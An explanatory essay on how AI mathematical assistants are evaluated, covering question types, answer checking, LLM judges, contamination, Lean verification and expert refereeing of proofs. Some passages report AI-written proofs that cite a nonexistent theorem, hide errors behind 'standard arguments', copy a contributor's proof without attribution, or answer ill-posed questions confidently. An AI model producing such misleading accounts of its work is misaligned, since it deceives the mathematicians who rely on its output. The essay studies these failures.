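# Evaluating mathematical assistants by type of question

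## The six types of question and what a test of each needs

A mathematical assistant is a general AI system that a mathematician queries in natural language, sometimes with web search, code or proof-checking software as tools. Almost all current assistants are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024) called such systems copilots and distinguished them from narrow systems such as AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems but takes its input in a formal language and cannot explain itself. An assistant should help with tasks ranging from literature search to counterexamples, in any field of mathematics, and leave its user with a better understanding of the result.

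Mathematicians have adopted AI assistants quickly. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Idrissi's *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), a mathematician's account of working with these models, mentions asking them for references, explanations of unfamiliar mathematics, code, possible approaches, counterexamples and proofs. A fair test of an assistant would cover that range, but the best-known tests cover only a small part of it.

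### What a competition score leaves out

When Frieder and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2024, developers evaluated most models on two collections of problems. GSM8K contains 8,500 arithmetic word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. MATH contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. A specialized version of Google's Gemini 1.5 had already reached 91% on MATH. Frieder and colleagues granted that such scores reflect some reasoning ability, but called the two datasets "largely irrelevant to mathematical practice".

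A problem can be hard because the argument takes ingenuity, or because its objects are defined through several layers of other definitions. Olympiad problems are hard only in the first way, because their statements are elementary but their solutions are clever. Much of algebraic geometry is hard in the second way, so a high score on a test of competition problems is weak evidence that a model can handle it. Most of these tests also compare only one number or formula with a stored answer, so a lucky guess earns the same mark as a sound derivation, and a wrong answer doesn't show where the reasoning failed.

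That last objection does not apply to the International Mathematical Olympiad, since contestants must write full proofs. But Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that the Chinese company's model dots-note-3.0 earned all 42 points in July 2026. A year earlier, the systems of Google DeepMind and OpenAI had earned 35 each. The exam cannot rank a model with a perfect score against a better one. Its six problems are also all of one kind, a self-contained question that calls for a solution.

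Skill at proving theorems does not seem to carry over evenly to other mathematical work. There is some reason to expect that a system able to prove new theorems can also manage smaller jobs, and *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) notes that OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems in October 2026. But Idrissi, who is happy to let models attempt main theorems as well as lemmas, is much less impressed by their exposition, in which elementary details fill several paragraphs while the key point gets only a passing phrase. This is one mathematician's experience rather than a measurement, but a test of proving alone would never detect such a gap. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, adds other work that proving isolated theorems does not exercise: choosing questions, developing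 definitions and connecting results.

### Six question types and three session types

Earlier papers also sorted mathematical tasks. Meadows and Freitas (2022), in *A Survey in Mathematical Language Processing*, chose five: matching symbols to their definitions, finding similar formulas, selecting known statements that would help a proof, solving word problems, and proving theorems in ordinary language. Several of these are tasks for a component of a larger program, and few people would ask an assistant to do them. Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, used five tags for questions that are closer to a mathematician's daily work: facts, overviews, computations, proofs or puzzles, and proof completion.

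The 2024 list of Frieder and colleagues puts computations and proofs under one heading, does the same with facts and overviews, and makes room for kinds of request that the tags had missed. It has six question types:

1. *School/university curriculum-like questions* come from teaching and have well-defined answers. They include arithmetic, symbolic calculation, word problems, problem-solving and proofs.
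2. *Proof-specific questions* are advanced questions about proofs. Is a proof effective, meaning that it produces the object or an algorithm for it, or does it only show that the object exists? What distinct strategies could prove the statement? Is the proof elementary or advanced?
3. *Mathematical explanations and intuition*, for instance through examples and counterexamples, are open-ended requests with potentially infinitely many correct answers.
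4. *Retrieval tasks* concern definitions and mathematical facts, from name to statement or the reverse. They range from "define this object" to asking which results bear on a proof, or whether someone has already proved a form of the statement.
5. *Informal proof completion* means checking or completing a proof in ordinary mathematical language, at best with a correction and with the gaps filled.
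6. *Mixed-mode interactions* require translation between formal and informal mathematics.

Several types on this list involve proofs, which can be confusing. A request to prove a textbook exercise is curriculum-like, while a question about whether the finished proof is effective is proof-specific. If the user supplies a proof with a gap, the request is for completion.

*AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) divides the tasks differently. It treats constructing counterexamples mainly as a job for systems that are each built for one narrow class of problems, and it discusses reasoning, retrieval and formal translation under general-purpose models. That division suits people who build systems, but the user's request is a better guide for evaluating an assistant, because the user does not care which architecture found the counterexample. Frieder and colleagues do not consider their own list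 exhaustive, and they point out that it poorly covers spoken mathematics, with its rapid exchange of high-level ideas.

The question type is what someone asks, and the session type is how they ask it. There are three session types. In a zero-shot session, the model gets only the prompt. In an in-context learning session, the prompt comes with background material: an explanation of the notation, the relevant chapter of a book, or similar questions with their proofs. In an interactive session, the user and the model work together over several turns. Almost every dataset that Frieder and colleagues examined was zero-shot, although ordinary work mixes all three types. They add that the right amount of detail depends on who is asking, and that no dataset available at the time accounted for this.

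### The parts of a test

One theorem will serve as an example throughout. Let X be a topological vector space, that is, a vector space with a topology that makes addition and scaling continuous. For two subsets A and B of X, write A + B for the set of all sums a + b with a in A and b in B. The theorem is that if A and B are compact, so is A + B. (A set is compact if every collection of open sets that covers it has a finite subcollection that still does. In the plane, the compact sets are exactly the closed and bounded ones.)

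An exercise in Walter Rudin's textbook *Functional Analysis* is to prove that the sum A + B of two compact sets is compact. Frieder and colleagues included it in GHOSTS, the dataset of 709 prompts that they built for their 2023 paper, and asked ChatGPT for a proof. The response, dated 31 January 2023, began "The statement is wrong in general" and offered a counterexample in the plane, with A the horizontal segment from −1 to 1 and B the vertical segment from −1 to 1. ChatGPT claimed that their sum, the full square with sides of length 2, "is not compact". The square is compact because it is bounded and contains its edges, so the example is consistent with the theorem. A human expert rated the response 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, attached three error codes and commented that A + B is compact.

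Like this example, any evaluation has an item, a response, a grader and a score. The item is one test question together with whatever a grader needs to score the response. The response is what the assistant returns. The grader can be a program, a person or a language model, which is usually called an LLM judge. The score can be a bare right or wrong, a number, or a number with labels for the kinds of error. Frieder and colleagues favour the labels, arguing that a single number is too weak a signal when mathematical arguments can fail in so many ways. Marking ChatGPT's response only as "wrong" would have hidden that the model computed the sum of the two segments correctly and then made a mistake about a basic fact of compactness.

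Many items contain a reference answer, the stored answer or proof that the grader compares the response with. Some have a rubric, a written list of what earns or loses credit. For example, a rubric for this exercise might give no credit to a response that denies the theorem.

The cheapest method is final-answer checking, in which a program scores only the end result. In the MATH dataset, for example, the model puts its final answer in a marked box for the program to check. This doesn't work for the theorem about A + B, where the answer is a proof. Human experts, who are scarce and expensive, or an LLM judge must grade it instead. In 2024, Frieder and colleagues thought models were too weak at the subject to grade mathematics unaided, and recommended that people annotate each item in detail to guide the judge. Models have improved enormously since then, but a model that solves problems well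 may not grade them well, so testers have to measure the two skills separately. Proof checking is a task for the assistant rather than a scoring method, in which the assistant receives a proof and must find the errors or gaps.

Contamination, the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data, affects every kind of item. The running example is an exercise in a standard textbook and is also in a public dataset that records the false counterexample and its correction, so a model that proves the theorem may be recalling a solution. Developers often screen for contamination by looking for runs of words that training texts share with test items, but Frieder and colleagues warn that this is not always enough for mathematics. They advise dataset builders to keep some items hidden and compare scores on the hidden and public parts. This comparison works only if the two parts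 match in field, difficulty and proof technique, and anyone who runs hidden items through a commercial service risks having them used as future training data.

### What Lean checks and what it does not

Formal mathematics seems to offer a way around unreliable graders, because a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean or Isabelle, mechanically checks proofs written in a formal language. Mathlib is Lean's main community library of formal mathematics. Autoformalization is machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language, and informalization is the reverse.

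A Lean user states a theorem in the formal language and then builds a proof, usually with tactics, which are programs that automate steps of the proof. Every tactic must produce a proof term, which a small core program called the kernel checks, so, as Lean's documentation explains, a bug in a tactic does not make the system unsound. A pass means that the kernel has accepted a proof of the formal statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports.

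Those imports matter because a user can write "sorry" where a proof is missing, and a theorem that depends on such a gap elsewhere still shows the editor's double check marks. The gap appears only when someone lists the axioms behind the theorem. Users can also declare their own axioms. Lean cannot check whether these are consistent, and a user could prove any statement from a false one.

The developers of Lean recommend a stricter procedure for proofs from untrusted sources, and they treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. Someone first writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then checks whether the submitted theorem matches that statement exactly, whether the proof uses only permitted axioms and, in its strictest mode, whether several independently written kernels accept the proof.

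Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the informal statement it translates. Suppose a translator writes the theorem about A + B for subsets of the plane instead of subsets of an arbitrary topological vector space. Lean will still accept a correct proof of this narrower claim. Idrissi concludes that someone must still check that the formal statement expresses the mathematics being claimed.

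### One theorem, six questions

We can ask a question of each type about the theorem on A + B. The types differ in how many correct responses they allow, and that number largely determines what a grader needs.

| Question type | Question | Right responses |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum-like | Prove that if A and B are compact, so is A + B. | Many |
| Proof-specific | Does the proof need the axiom of choice? | One |
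| Explanations and (counter)examples | Does the theorem survive if "compact" becomes "closed"? Show why or why not. | None that anyone can list in advance |
| Retrieval | What do mathematicians call A + B, and which known result gives the theorem? | Many, but few enough to list |
| Informal proof completion | Fill in the step deleted from this proof. | Many |
| Formal–informal translation | State the theorem in Lean. | Many |

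Where the table has "many", correct responses differ in wording or approach, but the item's author can fix the target beforehand, such as a proof of this theorem, the steps connecting these two lines, or a formal statement with this meaning. The question about closed sets has a less definite target. Its yes-or-no answer is settled, but the response is useful mainly for the argument or example supporting that answer, and an assistant may come up with one that the author never considered.

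The axiom of choice lets a mathematician pick one element from each of infinitely many nonempty sets at once, without a rule for picking. A question about whether a proof uses the axiom has a single answer only if the test item includes the proof, because one proof of a theorem may use the axiom while another avoids it.

The entries apply to these six questions, and other questions of the same types may differ. A curriculum-like question that asks for the value of an integral has one right answer, though it can be written in different ways. "What are the most important theorems in functional analysis?" is a retrieval task, and no author could list every acceptable reply. A question with a single right answer can still be a poor test item. A program can easily score yes-or-no questions, but an assistant that guesses at random will get about half of them right. To rule out guessing, the author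 also has to ask for the reason, which can take many forms.

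## Curriculum problems with a checkable answer

Final-answer checking suits curriculum-like questions that ask for a number, a formula or some other short object. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) notes that most research-level tests use it too. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 questions that 49 mathematicians wrote about published research, but still describes their style as that of exercises.

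Proving that A + B is compact does not give a numerical answer, but a related exercise does. The exercise is to find the area of A + D, where A is the horizontal segment from −1 to 1 in the plane and D is the disc of radius 1 around the origin. A + D is the region the disc covers as it slides from one unit left of the origin to one unit right. This region consists of a square with sides of length 2 and a half-disc of radius 1 at either end, so the reference answer is π + 4.

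### From response to score

The program first has to find the answer in a response that may run to several pages, so the prompt usually sets a fixed place for it, like the marked box in MATH. FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard problems by expert mathematicians, is stricter. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* requires the model to submit a short Python function that returns the answer as an object of a stated type.

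A model that submits no answer scores zero regardless of what it had worked out, and this happens often enough to change results. When Stump and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol web search but no code interpreter, it often used its whole token budget (its allowance of text) on searches. It returned no answer to 16 of the 100 questions and solved 68. With a code interpreter and a higher effort setting, it solved 90.

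The program then normalises the answers, removing differences that carry no meaning, such as spaces, a final full stop or the words "Area =". Formulas need more work because the typesetting language LaTeX has several ways to write the same fraction.

Then the program tests whether the two answers are equivalent. The crudest test is a string match, which compares them character by character and so wrongly rejects "4 + π" when the reference is "π + 4". A computer algebra system instead subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. It would accept both "4 + π" and "π + 2²". A decimal such as 7.1416 is harder to handle, since the tester must decide how close it has to be to the reference. When expressions can combine the usual functions freely enough, no algorithm can always decide whether two of them are equal.

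An LLM judge can handle more varied answers. Dekoninck and colleagues run MathArena, a platform that regularly tests new models. One of its tests, ArXivMath, takes final-answer questions from recent papers. Until August 2026 they scored it with a parser built on SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. As the questions got harder, the parser needed more and more manual fixes, so they switched to an LLM judge. The judge compares two short answers, which is much easier than grading a proof, and on all earlier editions it agreed with the established label for 99.65% of responses.

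The judge's accuracy also depends on what it is shown. In *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) show the judge only the reference answer and the model's answer. This prevents the model's reasoning from swaying the judge, but sometimes the question is needed to determine whether two answers are equivalent. For example, "n − 4" and "3" are the same answer if the question sets n = 7.

Carefully built graders can still reject correct answers. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a fault found in January 2026 in the grader for one problem. GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 had all solved the problem but received no credit. The private set has 48 problems, so each one counts for about two percentage points of a model's score.

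The opposite error is accepting a right answer that came from wrong reasoning. Suppose a response claims that the area of A + D is the area of the disc plus the square of the segment's length. That gives π + 2², which is correct, so the response gets full marks. But the rule is false, since for a segment of length 3 it gives π + 9 instead of π + 6. A careful author would have chosen length 3, but no choice of numbers protects against every false rule.

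Wrong answers also differ in ways the score does not record. Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra presented all 13 of its wrong ArXivMath answers as guesses. A user can act on such a warning, but each answer still scored zero, just as a confident mistake would.

### Making a question checkable

The grader needs one short answer to check against, so question writers have to reshape their mathematics to provide one. Stump and colleagues told contributors that every question must have a unique, well-defined and "unguessable" answer, meaning that someone allowed several guesses should have no realistic chance of finding it without working out any details. The guidelines ruled out answers that are proofs or that consist of necessary or sufficient conditions.

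One resulting question is how many permutations of size 20 have exactly 30 inversions and avoid the patterns 1324 and 2314. An inversion is a pair of entries in which the larger comes first. A permutation avoids 1324 if no four of its entries, read from left to right, have the same relative order as 1, 3, 2, 4. A mathematician would usually want a formula for every size and a proof, but a program can check a single large number, and such a number is too hard to guess. Other contributors had more trouble preventing guesses, because several questions turned out to have only a few possible answers.

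Much of mathematics cannot be tested well with questions that have a checkable answer. "Is A + B compact?" has a unique answer, "yes", but a student could guess it. The area question is usable, but a student could solve it without knowing what compactness is. According to The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution*, Son and colleagues concede that questions with clean numerical answers leave out large parts of higher mathematics that proofs, constructions or counterexamples would test better.

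The format also affects who does well. Son and colleagues gave 79 of their problems to five teams of five people, who had about four and a half hours to work on them. The team of researchers with PhDs scored below the best undergraduate teams, whose members had olympiad experience. Son and colleagues attribute this to the time limit, which favours short solutions, and the spread of topics, which gives a specialist little advantage. A high score on research-level questions with short answers is therefore weaker evidence of research ability than the label "research-level" suggests.

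Authors also select questions by difficulty, usually by trying them on existing models. The Leipzig collection admitted only questions that at most three of five current models answered correctly. SOOHAK, the collection of Son and colleagues, has a Challenge part of 340 problems. Problems from its main submission system qualified for this part only if every model in a panel of large open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, failed to solve them. This biases comparisons against the models in the panel. Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B were among them, and their later scores of 8% and 11% on the Challenge part are low partly because the selection excluded problems they had solved.

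### Sampling error

A score is an estimate from a sample of questions. Suppose a model would correctly answer a fraction p of all questions of some kind, and a test contains n of them, chosen at random. Each item scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The average over n independent items has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of this is the standard error:

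standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Since p is unknown, the observed score is used in its place. A score of 70% on 100 items has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. The observed score lies within two standard errors of p about 95% of the time, so a result of 70% is compatible with a p from about 61% to 79%. For 6 right answers out of 10, the standard error is about 15 points and the range is roughly 30% to 90%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

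Epoch AI reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% ± 3% on 290 problems and 19% ± 6% on 48 problems from the old FrontierMath. These margins match one standard error, so doubling them gives the 95% range.

When two models answer the same questions, only the questions that one solved and the other didn't can show which model is better. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 91 of the Leipzig questions and GPT-6 Astra Pro, nominally the stronger configuration, solved 88. Both models solved 85 of the same questions, so Astra alone solved six and Astra Pro alone solved three. The standard error of the difference is about √(6 + 3) = 3 questions, which is as large as the difference.

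Models also vary from run to run. Stump and colleagues had GPT-5.5 answer each question 20 times. It was right in 52% of all runs, but it solved 75 of the 100 questions at least once and only 27 every time. A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). The average over runs is more useful to someone who asks once and cannot recognize a right answer, while the number of questions solved at least once matters more to someone who can easily check the answers.

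Running each question more times reduces the effect of chance on the score, but it does not change the selection of questions. Of the 100 Leipzig questions, 36 involve algebraic geometry and one involves probability theory. The standard error does not account for the possibility that the score may be a poor guide to how an assistant performs on a probabilist's work.

It also does not cover wrong reference answers. Epoch AI re-reviewed a random subsample of FrontierMath and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In June 2026, after an AI-assisted review, it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. Son and colleagues estimate at most 5% substantive errors in their own collection, because an outside organization flagged about 5% of a random sample. That bound is somewhat doubtful, since FrontierMath's similar estimate turned out to be too low. At Leipzig, reviewers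 removed three questions, and contributors corrected four more reference answers during the later test rounds, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

### Contamination and three remedies

The questions and answers in GSM8K and MATH have been on the web since 2021, so later models may have been trained on them. Early language models solved under 10% of MATH, and about three years later Gemini 1.5 reached 91%. Some of that rise is real progress, but the score alone is not enough to tell how much. When the open-weight model QwQ matched Gemini's result, Frieder and colleagues pointed out that nobody had reported testing QwQ for contamination.

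The most direct remedy is to keep the items private. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338 problems in the corrected FrontierMath, so outsiders cannot check the rest for errors. Secrecy is also rarely complete. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it. Test runs also expose the problems to the company hosting the model, which is why Epoch AI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through a different company's servers. Son and colleagues let at most two reviewers see a submission before its author agreed to include it, but they plan to release the whole collection in late 2026, which will end the protection.

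Another remedy is to vary old items. GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple built in 2024, turns GSM8K problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. Models tended to score lower when only the numbers changed, as one would expect if they had partly memorized the originals. Variation can detect memorized answers but not memorized methods, because a model that has seen the solution for a segment of length 2 can repeat its steps for length 3. It is debatable whether that is contamination or learning. Some contributors to SOOHAK-Mini, an easier companion set, reworked contest problems in this way and found that strong models often solved the new versions quickly.

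Testers can also draw questions from papers newer than the models, as Dekoninck and colleagues do every month for ArXivMath. A language model reads the abstracts of recent papers and discards about 95% of the papers. It then extracts a question and answer from the full text of each remaining paper, and in a separate pass checks that the paper supports the answer and that the question does not reveal it. Finally, a person reviews the candidates. Since August 2026 the researchers have favoured questions that were open until the paper settled them, and 25 of the 57 August questions came from such papers. Each edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human review, and they retire it after three months.

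This method has to run continuously, and there was no July 2026 edition for lack of money. The models must also work without internet access, because otherwise they could look up the source paper, so the test leaves out a tool that mathematicians ordinarily use. Dekoninck and colleagues report that models score about the same on editions from before and after the models' release, and take this as evidence against contamination. But each edition has only about 50 questions, so the comparison would miss an advantage of a few points.

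The Leipzig questions also started from published papers, but the collection is fixed. The questions, without their answers, have been public since June 2026, and every model in the September test came out after that. Stump and colleagues expect future scores to rise for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability, and they say this may already have begun.

### Scores in late 2026

| Test | Items | High score | Model | Standard error |
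|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (v2) | 285 private | 87% | Claude Fable 5 | 2 points |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 41 private | 88% | Claude Fable 5 | 5 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 74.2%, with tools | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 point |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 68% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.5 points |
| ArXivMath, August edition | 57 | 96.5% | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.5 points |
| Benchmarks in Leipzig | 100 | 91% | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3 points |
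| SOOHAK Challenge | 340 | 30.4% | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.5 points |

The FrontierMath figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Claude Fable 5 did no worse on Tier 4, which contains the hardest problems, than on the others. Its 13-point lead over GPT-5.5 corresponds to about five problems. The improvement since the start of 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, is much larger and clear.

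At Leipzig, the best single run rose from 44 correct answers in May to 91 in September. The May models had neither web search nor code execution, so better models account for only part of the gain. Stump and colleagues conclude that exercise-style questions about published research no longer separate the best models, though they still separate the others. In September, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 41 correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.4% on the October edition of ArXivMath, about twice the 45.7% of the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

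Humanity's Last Exam covers many disciplines, so its overall score does not measure mathematics alone. The 74.2% is from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). HLE-Diamond is a refined version by the same makers, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the 68% in October 2026. "With tools" includes web search, which adds a route for contamination because the model can find the answers during the test. The web page *Humanity's Last Exam* describes the precautions for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The testers blocked sites known to discuss the exam, a second model checked every transcript for signs of a looked-up answer, and confirmed cases counted as wrong. Mythos Preview scored 64.7% with tools and 56.8% without.

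The SOOHAK figure is low mainly because it is old. Gemini 3 Pro dates from November 2025, and models competing with its successors doubled the best score on the Leipzig questions in four months.

### Questions that have no answer

In all these tests, a model earns credit for producing an answer, and every item is supposed to have one, but real questions often don't. For example, a user might ask for the area of the sum of two segments, each of length 2. The sum is a parallelogram with area 4 sin θ, where θ is the angle between the segments. The question does not give the angle, so it has no answer, and a model that replies "4" has assumed a right angle without saying so.

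SOOHAK contains 99 ill-posed questions in a part called Refusal. Son and colleagues took them from submissions they had rejected for contradictions, missing assumptions or the lack of a unique answer. To get credit, a response must point out that the question is ill-posed. It fails if it gives a specific answer as though nothing were wrong, or if it declines without engaging with the mathematics.

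Among the eleven models in the main comparison, GLM-5 did best on the Refusal items, averaging 49.5% over three runs, although it scored under 10% on the Challenge problems. Gemini 3 Pro, which led on the Challenge problems, scored 41.4% on Refusal, and Qwen3-235B scored 2.7%. When GPT-OSS-120B ran with a higher reasoning setting and a larger token budget, the share of Challenge problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 29.7%, but the same measure on the Refusal items fell from 60.6% to 55.6%.

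## Problems that ask for a proof

A program cannot grade a proof that the sum A + B of two compact sets is compact by comparing it with a stored proof, because correct proofs can differ. One proof uses A × B, the set of all pairs (a, b) with a in A and b in B. This set is compact because A and B are, and addition maps it continuously onto A + B. Continuous maps send compact sets to compact sets, so A + B is compact. Another proof uses nets, which generalize sequences. A set is compact exactly when every net in it has a subnet that converges to a point of the set. Given a net of sums aᵢ + bᵢ, there is a subnet along which the aᵢ converge to a point of A, and a further subnet along which the bᵢ also converge to a point of B. Addition is continuous, so the sums converge along this further subnet to a point of A + B.

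Two complete proofs of the same statement can have almost no sentence in common. Even two authors who take the same approach will differ in notation and in how many steps they leave to the reader. Because a false proof can also differ from the reference proof by one word, the grader has to follow the argument rather than compare the wording.

### Expert referees

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems with unpublished solutions. Its first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and the Harvard Mathematics Department says some solutions were nearly impossible to vet. For the second round, in June, the organizers graded solutions the way journals review papers.

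*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten problems from the contributors' own research, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. The contributors first tried their problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the ten. The organizers then ran four systems, giving each 24 hours and no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses built by academic teams. A harness is a program that queries public models many times and has them check each other's work. Server errors prevented one system from answering one problem, which left 39 solutions. Thirty specialists met for two days to referee them without knowing which system had written each one. Each solution had two or three referees.

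Referees gave each proof one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. Under the organizers' rules, a proof with an error got minor rather than major revisions only if the referee was so sure a specialist could fix the error that nobody would need to check the fix. Poor writing or missing citations could not lower the verdict on a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions.

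| System | Main model | Solutions accepted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

Seven problems got at least one accepted solution. Five of the 17 accepted solutions were essentially flawless. The Princeton team reported technical faults during its run, so its result probably understates the system's ability.

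Problem 3 shows why the referees could not simply compare a solution with the contributors' own. The task was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality always holds. The contributors had proved it for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, while ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k and for p = 2/k when k ≥ 6. The referees accepted this as correct and partly new. On problem 5, about a random process, ProofCouncil proved a stronger intermediate result than the human authors had.

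No system made substantial progress on problem 4, in metric geometry, and the best solutions to problems 8 and 10 needed major revisions. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature (*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, 2026). Problem 2, by contrast, closely resembled a theorem its contributor had already published, and three systems solved it by adapting his proof. Some copied his terminology and even his labels without citing the paper, but their solutions still passed because they were judged on correctness.

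The errors in the failed proofs were often hard to find. The proofs tended to give routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the difficult one, with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a citation. ChatGPT's solution to problem 4 quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's contributor and deduced the result from it in a few lines, but the paper contains no such theorem. Its solution to problem 5 cited a real result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning outside a negligible set. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error. The gap in one solution to problem 8 was a supposedly known fact. The referees thought it was probably true but could not find it in the literature, and they spent a long time trying to prove it themselves.

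Grading proofs takes experts a lot of time and effort. In Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Williams calls grading an AI solution "a painful, thankless task". The two-day grading meeting took the place of journal review, which takes half a year or more for a typical proof.

### Results since June

The June scores are already out of date. First Proof (2026) reported on a third round in October, in which ProofCouncil, now running on newer models, solved nine of ten new problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The one open-weight entrant, built on Kimi K3, made major errors in all its solutions. The scoring now deducts points for wrong solutions, to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they cannot solve it.

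First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) also lists separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, so readers can now see when a passing solution borrows without citation. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions got a negative average score for exposition.

AI systems have also proved many results that no human had proved. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) describe OpenAI's release of 6 October, which covered 372 open problems. The release included full solutions to 63% of them and solutions to special cases of another 27%. They consider at least three of the results to be at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Of the results, 42% came with a complete machine-checked proof in Lean. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three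 proofs and repaired 14. More than 200 results came without a complete Lean proof, so finding any errors in them depends on human readers or LLM judges. First Proof had needed 30 specialists to review 39 solutions.

### A proof and a number from the same problem

The ProofCouncil team also runs a private test, *IMProofBench*, that combines expert grading with final-answer checking. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) collected 77 research-level problems that require a proof and 129 follow-up questions with short answers. The models can search the web, run Python and use mathematical software such as SageMath. Each problem's author grades the proof from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete) without knowing which model wrote it, and marks the kinds of error it contains. A program scores the answers to the follow-up questions.

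One problem asks for a closed formula, valid for every g ≥ 2, for the number of stable graphs of genus g with three edges. (Stable graphs are a tool of algebraic geometry.) The follow-up questions ask for the number when g is 3, 8 and 10,000. One model found a closed formula and received 3 points. Another gave a formula that contained a sum from 1 to g and received 2. A computer can evaluate either formula at 10,000, so the follow-up questions do not distinguish the two responses.

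GPT-5.4, the best of the models with graded proofs, completely solved an estimated 49% of the problems, where a statistical model filled in missing grades. On the 40 problems that ask for both a short answer and a proof, it scored 75% on the short answers. The correlation between the two kinds of score across models was 0.51, so a short-answer score gives some information about proof writing but cannot replace a grade for the proof.

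Expert graders also disagree. When several graders scored the same IMProofBench responses, they gave identical grades in 56% of cases and grades within one point in 90%. On the four-grade scale, a one-point difference can separate a complete proof from an incomplete one.

### Rubrics and checkpoints

A rubric makes grading more consistent by splitting one judgement into several smaller ones. Consider this attempt at the running exercise:

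> A × B is compact because A and B are. Addition maps A × B onto A + B. The image of a compact set is compact, so A + B is compact.

The last sentence is false as written, because a discontinuous map can send a compact set to a noncompact one. The writer may have taken continuity for granted, since it is part of the definition of a topological vector space, or may not have known that the argument needs it. The table gives the attempt's grades under a strict rubric, which credits only what is on the page, and a lenient one, which lets the grader supply an obvious missing step for a deduction of one point.

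| Checkpoint | Points available | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A × B is compact | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Addition maps A × B onto A + B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Addition is continuous | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Continuous maps send compact sets to compact sets | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 6 |

First Proof's referees would presumably have asked for minor revisions, because the fix is a single clause that nobody would need to check. A lecturer in a first topology course could reasonably prefer the strict grade, since knowing where the proof uses continuity is much of the point of the exercise. A score of 3 or 6 is therefore hard to interpret without the rubric.

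The checkpoints also fit only one route. The proof with nets never mentions A × B, and a grader who followed the table exactly would give it two points, for continuity. The graders in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) were told to treat the rubric as a guide and give credit for other valid routes. The paper's dataset, ProofBench, contains 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems, and experts scored each proof from 0 to 7. A language model drafted a rubric for each problem from the reference solutions, and the experts considered about 85% of these rubrics reasonable. One rubric has four checkpoints worth 1, 2, 2 and 2 points, caps the score at 3 for a solution that stops after the second, and gives no points for working out specific examples. When more than one expert scored a proof, their scores were within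 one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

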